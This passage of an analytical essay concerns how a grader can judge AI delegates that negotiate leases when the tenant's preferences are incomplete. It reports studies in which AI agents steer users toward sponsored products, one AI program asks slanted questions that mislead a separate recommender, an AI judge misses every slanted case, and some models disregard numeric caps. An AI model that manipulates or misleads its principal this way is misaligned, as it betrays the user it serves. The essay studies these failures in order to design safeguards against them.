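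A cap on maximum regret leaves more freedom. A cap of 0.30 forbids B and permits A and C, which lowers the slack from 0.40 to 0.30. If the delegate is loyal, a tenant who would have liked B best loses at most 0.05 with the better of the other two. A cap of 0.15 permits only A and lowers the slack to 0.133, but a tenant with equal weights then loses the whole 0.133, because even a loyal delegate can't sign C for her. Economists describe this as a choice between control and flexibility. Which deals a cap permits also depends on the scale. If the grader measures losses in monthly rent, C has the smallest maximum regret, at \$150, and a cap at that level would forbid A.

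The delegate may not obey a cap. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, a price limit in dollars nearly closed the gap between rich and poor users for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking in words for the cheapest option was less reliable. This is some reason to write a cap as a number the delegate can check, such as a highest rent for each kind of break clause, and to have separate software refuse anything above it.

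Another remedy is to show the tenant the undominated leases and let her choose. In principle this removes the slack, since she can pick the one she likes best. But in Anthropic's trial, a persuasive agent largely determined which option the analysts took, even though they made every choice themselves. Ordinary principals may be easier to sway. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 152 people with little or moderate investment experience moved further towards an AI's advice than 88 more experienced people did, although this analysis was exploratory.

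Showing the tenant the leases in a table may help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced sponsored recommendations in 12 models and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in every one, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A table listing the rent, break clause and repairs for A, B and C leaves less room for a sales pitch than a paragraph of advice. The tenant could also record her choice before the delegate comments. If she picks A and changes to B after talking to the delegate, the grader has something to investigate. Neither measure helps if the delegate omits the best lease.

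A biased delegate can also influence the tenant earlier, through the questions it asks, so it is worth having someone else ask them. Li tested this with simulated shoppers. One program asked the shopper a single question, and another, which didn't know which product had a sponsor, made the recommendation. In one example, two pairs of headphones tied on one feature, and each was much better than the other on one of two other features. The program asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more, which covered only one of the two features that differed. Two shoppers with opposite priorities would both truthfully answer "comfort", so the recommender would choose the same headphones for both, and one shopper would get the wrong pair.

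Over 40 test cases, slanted questions like this raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%. They made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. Li had explicitly told the program to leave out the rival's strength. When the instruction only mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product, the recommendations didn't change.

A limit on maximum regret detected much of the damage from slanted questions. The worst-case loss of the recommended product was at most 0.05 in 34 of the 40 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 after a slanted one. An AI judge that checked whether the recommendations fitted the shoppers' answers passed all 20 of the slanted cases it saw, including five with a true loss above 0.05. So high remaining regret can be a sign of poor questions even when all the answers are honest and the recommendation follows from them.

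For the uncertified cases, Li asked a second, neutral question, which reduced the average loss to 0.0008. Asking the neutral question at the start worked just as well and took less of the shopper's time. This is a reason to use an independent questioner from the start rather than audit the delegate's own questions. But the questioner still has to know which leases are available to ask about the right trade-offs, and in a real negotiation it would usually have to get that list from the delegate.

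## Preferences not yet asked about and preferences that are indeterminate

Even if a neutral questioner with a complete list of leases asks the tenant to choose between A and C, she may be unable to answer. She may need an evening to think about it, or she may have thought about it for weeks and still have no preference to report. In both cases the set of admissible utilities has many members, but every regret figure so far depends on the assumption that one of them is hers.

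The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, where a person hasn't ranked two options but might do so with more thought or information, from assertive incompleteness, where her considered view is that they can't be ranked. An unelicited preference is even easier to deal with than a tentative gap, because the tenant already has the answer and only needs to be asked. No question can elicit an indeterminate preference, because the tenant has no answer to give. The grader's numbers therefore mean different things depending on whether a preference is unelicited or indeterminate.

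| | The preference is unelicited | The preference is indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| True utility function | One of the admissible ones | None of them |
| A's maximum regret of 0.133 | The most she can have lost | The widest disagreement among her own standards |
| Signing A when C was attainable | May be an error | No error |
| Asking "A or C?" | Narrows the set correctly | Manufactures a preference if she has to answer |

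She can choose sensibly even when she has no preference. In the lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen argues that a person can reason soundly to a maximal option, one that no other option beats, without finding a best one. The undominated leases are maximal. Sen's favorite illustration is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. Either haystack would have been a reasonable choice, and starving was worse than both.

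### Why a person might have no preference

Aumann's theory, which drops the completeness axiom, describes a person who knows the probabilities but has no exact tastes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells one of Aumann's examples. Someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. There needn't be an exact probability at which her preference flips, and over some range in between she may have no preference. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, points out that choices reveal preferences directly only if we already assume that preferences are complete. An economist who offered her the two and took her pick as her preference would be making that assumption.

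Truman Bewley attributed the gap to beliefs instead. His decision-maker has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and ranks one option above another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. The tenant might know exactly what an easy exit is worth if her employer moves her, but not know whether the chance of that is 10% or 40%. Bewley added an inertia assumption, that she stays with what she has unless something else is better under every distribution. The objection is that her choice then depends on what she happened to start with.

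The philosopher Isaac Levi attributes the gap to values that a person hasn't reconciled when she has to act. He would allow her only options that are best under at least one of the rankings she still takes seriously, because an option that all of them place below something else has little to recommend it. His standard is stricter than Sen's. Before the tenant gives her order of importance, Sen would let a delegate sign lease E because no other lease dominates it, but Levi wouldn't, because E isn't the best of the five under any of her rankings.

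If the tenant has a true weighting, Levi is clearly right about E, because it scores at least 0.08 below the best lease whatever that weighting is. If she has none, this is less clear, because A beats E by some of her standards and B beats it by others, but no single lease beats it by all of them. A critic of Levi can say that E is a reasonable compromise between standards the tenant can't reconcile. I still find E hard to defend, because a random choice between A and B has a better average score on all three issues.

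Ruth Chang denies that there is a gap. She holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) explain her argument in *Small amendment arguments*. She first argues that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, and then that they are still comparable. For the second step, she starts from an option so poor that anyone can compare it with its rival, and improves it a little at a time. She argues that a small improvement in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the pair is still comparable at the end. Critics reply that this resembles the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. The grader doesn't have to settle this, because she can't fault a delegate for signing A over C whether the two are on a par or incomparable.

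John Broome attributes this to vagueness. Suppose A's rent rises a dollar at a time. At first A is clearly better for the tenant than C, and at the end it is clearly worse. Broome argues that in between it is vague which is better, rather than definitely true that neither is. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that C is better than A, and not false that A is better than C, then A is better. Given this principle, a range of rents where neither is better would need exact edges, and it is hard to believe that they are exact to the dollar. Philosophers who reject the conclusion usually reject the principle, because a claim that isn't false may still not be true. On Broome's view, each admissible weighting is one way of making "better for her" precise, and a dominance verdict is true on all of them.

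### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a standard test for telling a gap from indifference. The tenant can't rank A and C. The questioner then lowers A's rent by \$25 a month, to \$1,525, and asks again. If the tenant had valued A and C exactly equally, the discount would make her prefer A. If she still can't rank them, she wasn't indifferent between them at the original rent.

Van Hees and colleagues identify the exact assumption this needs, which is that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. They show that the test also works with a slight worsening, or with a change she doesn't care about, but each version needs its own matching assumption. Without the first assumption, an observer can't rule out that her preferences are complete. She may treat any difference under \$50 as too small to decide between two quite different flats, and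 so be indifferent between C and A at either rent, while still preferring A at the lower rent to A at the higher one. Her preferences are then complete, although indifference doesn't carry over from one pair to the next.

Varying the discount helps to detect this. If the tenant's uncertainty extends over the whole triangle of weightings, A's rent would have to fall to \$1,350 before A was better than C under every weighting, and rise to \$1,700 before C was at least as good as A under every weighting. This assumes that every dollar counts the same, even below \$1,500. If the tenant hesitates across that whole \$350 range, a failure to notice small sums is unlikely to be the reason.

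A tenant who answers "I can't say" both times may still have a preference she doesn't know. Suppose her true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but she has never worked them out. C is worth 0.600 to her, A 0.570 and the discounted A 0.595. If she knew her weights, she would choose C over A with or without the discount. Because she doesn't, she gives the same answers as a tenant with no preference.

The best way to tell the two apart is to give her time and information. The questioner can let her visit both flats and find out her employer's plans, then ask again a week later. If she gives an answer and keeps to it, the gap was tentative. If she still has no answer, the evidence for a real gap grows, but it is never conclusive because the next question might have settled it. If she does answer, she may have formed that answer because people kept asking.

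### What people do when they can decline to choose

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid \$2 if the word was a verb and \$14 if it wasn't. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers fed the answers into an algorithm that predicted what each person would choose in a different pair, and based payment on the prediction. They left out "don't know" answers, so participants didn't have to worry that giving one would lead to a coin toss.

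Although 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Those who used it did so 3.3 times on average, with a maximum of 17. Participants seem to have understood that "don't know" differs from indifference, since 93% ranked a gamble the same as itself and under 1% said they didn't know. They also used "don't know" for gambles that were further apart than the ones they ranked the same. This is relevant to the lease, where the tenant can easily compare A with a more expensive version of A but may struggle to compare A with C.

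The gaps came mostly from tastes, as in Aumann's theory, rather than from beliefs, as in Bewley's. People who were sure of the chance of a verb reported gaps nearly as often (36%) as people who were unsure (43%), and the figure was 37% when the researchers told new participants the exact probability. If tenants are similar, learning more about the employer's plans often won't settle whether a tenant prefers A or C. Leases have more dimensions than these gambles, and Nielsen and Rigotti expect more gaps in complex choices. When they hid some amounts behind symbols and made the sums awkward, 76% of participants said "don't know" at least once.

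The same people also faced every pair without the last two answers. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had given when free to decline. Their forced choices broke transitivity 4.0% of the time, against 1.7% for their freely stated strict preferences (3.3% if we count violations that involve indifference). Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals show gaps in people's preferences that they aren't aware of, which would raise the share with incomplete preferences to 98%. That figure is weak evidence of such gaps, because people who reversed one answer in seven at random would almost all do so at least once in 45 questions. The stronger evidence is that reversals were most common on the pairs that other participants couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of pairs.

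Other researchers have used different methods to look for gaps in preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti review the results but caution that they know of no other experiment in a directly comparable setting.

| What participants could do | Share who did it |
|---|---|
| Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
| Pay a small cost to postpone choosing a headset | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" and have the question left out | 39% |
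| Ask for a random choice over a range of offers | 50–75% |
| Choose differently when the same question came up again | 70% |
| Mark a range where they felt unsure, but still choose | 87% |

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, pioneered the method of postponement. Participants choosing between lotteries could pay a small cost to postpone their choice, and the researchers concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the design assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. Paying to wait also makes sense for someone whose incompleteness is tentative, meaning that she expects to know her mind better later. A person who is convinced that two options can't be ranked has little reason to pay, so a grader using this method would probably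 not detect that her preferences are incomplete.

Randomising has the opposite problem, because people may do it for fun or to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate these explanations from incomplete preferences. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with complete preferences that satisfy certainty independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same sure payment shouldn't change which is better. They designed their second experiment to distinguish incomplete preferences from complete preferences that violate this condition. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the outcome as showing that some people randomise because their preferences are incomplete, and others just because they like to.

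None of these experiments cleanly identifies assertive incompleteness, because people may naturally answer "I don't know" either when they have no preference or when they have one but haven't yet worked out what it is. The experiments do show that people answer less consistently when they are pressed for an answer.

### Two permissible moves that end in a loss

Suppose the landlord offers A at \$1,550 and the delegate asks for C instead, which is permissible because neither dominates the other. The landlord agrees, then proposes A again at \$1,575. The delegate accepts, which is also permissible because C and the more expensive A are unranked. The tenant now pays \$25 a month more for a lease her delegate could have signed at the start. The delegate could repeat these two moves until the rent reached \$1,675. Only at \$1,700 would C dominate A, so that the delegate could no longer accept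 A in place of C.

If the tenant has a true weighting, at least one of the first two moves was a mistake. If she prefers A to C, leaving A was wrong. Otherwise, she must prefer C to the more expensive A, so going back was wrong. If her preference is indeterminate, neither move was wrong by itself, but the result is still bad. The grader can prove the loss in both cases because the original A was attainable and dominates what the delegate signed.

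Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Gustafsson uses it to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. He grants that this version is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the victim may stop at C, but he thinks it is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free. He thinks the mistake is the first trade. By the second, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, so it shouldn't affect the choice. He argues that if trading A for C is irrational when the delegate later returns to A, it must also be irrational when the delegate stays with C, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what actually happens afterwards.

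A cautious delegate would therefore not give up A for a choice between C and a more expensive A. But Gustafsson shows that this caution can itself be exploited. In the lease example, the landlord would announce four offers, making each one only if the delegate has refused the one before. If the delegate refuses all four, the tenant is left with A at \$1,550.

1. A at \$1,575.
2. A at \$1,600.
3. C.
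4. C with \$25 a month added to the rent.

The delegate reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might choose either way. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the more expensive C, and the alternative, A, is no better than C. Being cautious, it accepts C at the third offer. The second offer is then effectively a choice between A at \$1,600 and C, and the delegate might again choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying \$1,600 for A, and the other possible outcome, C, is no better than A at \$1,575. So the delegate accepts the first offer and pays \$25 a month for no benefit.

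*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that arguments like this are not theorems and rest on substantive assumptions, one of them probably false. The obvious candidate is the assumption that only the options still open should matter to a choice. An agent can protect itself by remembering which options it has turned down and never choosing anything it likes less than one of them. A delegate with this rule can move from A to C but won't then move to a more expensive A. It can also refuse all four offers above, because it expects to follow the rule at the later steps. Critics answer that such a delegate ends up acting as if it preferred C to the more expensive A, so the rule has in effect filled the gap in its preferences. Defenders point out that the rule never makes the delegate act against a preference it has.

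I think the memory rule is clearly better for a delegate. Sunk costs may be irrelevant to someone choosing for herself, but the tenant is instructing an agent, and she has good reason to prefer one whose moves don't add up to a loss. The delegate also already has a log of the offers. However, the rule takes into account only past events. If asking for C would have led the landlord to offer A at \$1,525, a delegate that signed A at \$1,550 has obeyed the rule and missed a better deal. To avoid this, it would have to compare whole plans, which requires forecasting what the landlord will do.

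Bewley's inertia also prevents the loss, since a delegate holding A won't trade it for C. But if the landlord opens with B, the delegate will hold on to B just as firmly, which gives a great advantage to whoever makes the first offer. The delegate can also avoid the two losing moves by adopting one weighting from inside the triangle and keeping to it. Gustafsson notes that completeness doesn't require a stored opinion on every pair, only a procedure for producing one, much as a calculator doesn't store every sum. A fixed weighting is such a procedure, but it belongs to the delegate. Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows that the delegate should act consistently, not that the tenant has the preferences the delegate acts on.

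### A discount on an unopened envelope

Caspar Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening concerns preference gaps under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains lease A and which contains lease C, and the landlord takes \$25 a month off whichever lease is in the left envelope. The delegate must sign one envelope unopened. Each is equally likely to hold either lease and only the left one is discounted, so it seems the delegate should take the left. But however the coin landed, the choice is either between A with the discount and C without it, or between C with the discount and A without it, and the tenant can't rank either pair. So it also seems that taking the right-hand envelope can't be a mistake.

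The left envelope has the higher average under every admissible utility, by \$25 a month, so a grader who accepts the multi-utility theorem has to favor it. The opposing view is close to the Never Worse Principle: if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't disprefer it. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity. A delegate that took the right envelope and found C made a poor choice, but its deal passes the dominance test against the discounted A. The grader will see the error only if she judges the choice by what the delegate knew at the time.

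### Keeping an outer set and an inner set

The grader can allow for both kinds of gap by keeping two sets of utility functions. The outer set, the one used so far, contains every function consistent with what the tenant has said. The inner set contains the functions that no further questioning, information or reflection would remove. It has one member (apart from rescaling) if her preferences are complete, and several if some are indeterminate. As long as her statements are accurate, the inner set lies inside the outer one.

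Suppose that after several long conversations she is sure that repairs deserve 0.2 of the weight, rent between 0.5 and 0.6, and flexibility the rest, but nothing narrows the range further. These are the maximum regrets of the three undominated leases over each set of weights.

| Lease | Outer set | Inner set | Verdict over the inner set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.133 | 0.03 | Unranked with C |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | Worse than C by at least 0.03 |
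| C | 0.30 | 0.04 | Unranked with A |

B passes the dominance test on the outer set, but the tenant would have chosen C over B if asked. Her preference had not been elicited, but a delegate that signed B still made an error. Choosing either of A and C over the other would not have been an error, although a delegate that made that choice to earn a commission would still have been disloyal.

The outer set is enough to show that a deal was bad. If C beats D under every function consistent with the tenant's statements, C also beats D under every function in the inner set, so the grader doesn't need to know why the outer set is large. To clear a delegate of error, the grader needs the inner set. She has to know that the disagreement over A and C would survive further questions, and not having asked them is no evidence that it would. When functions in the outer set disagree about a pair and she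 doesn't know whether those in the inner set do too, the appropriate verdict is "unsettled", and she should ask the tenant another question. Maximum regret over the outer set is still an upper limit on what the tenant lost, but maximum regret over an inner set with several members no longer measures a loss against any true value.

Finding the inner set is much harder than finding the outer one. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes. For *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered an experiment that lets people defer some choices so that the researchers can record utility as a range. For a tenant, the grader could use a simpler routine. It could ask about the pair with "I can't say" as a permitted answer, ask again with a discount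 on one lease, and repeat both questions a week later, after she has had a chance to learn more. If she still can't say, the grader has some reason to believe that the inner set contains at least one function that favors A and at least one that favors C.

The grader shouldn't turn "I can't say" into an inequality, and least of all into an exact tie. A tie would mean that a dollar off either lease settles the tenant's choice, and the discount question has just shown that it doesn't. Forcing an answer is just as risky. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them when they choose. If the tenant does this under pressure and says "C", the grader's inequality removes every weighting that favors A. The outer set then no longer contains all of the inner set, and the next delegate that signs A fails because of a preference the questioner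 created.

A developer may still want one number for each delegate. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, prove that this can't be done neutrally. When preferences are incomplete, each person's well-being is a range, and any measure that satisfies four natural axioms has to be a weighted average of the lowest and highest values in that range (the Hurwicz criterion). Over the tenant's inner set, A is worth between 0.57 and 0.64 and C is worth 0.60, so A scores higher than C only if the highest value gets more than about 43% of the weight. Asking the tenant more about rent and repairs won't determine that weight, so whoever publishes the ranking has to choose it and report it.
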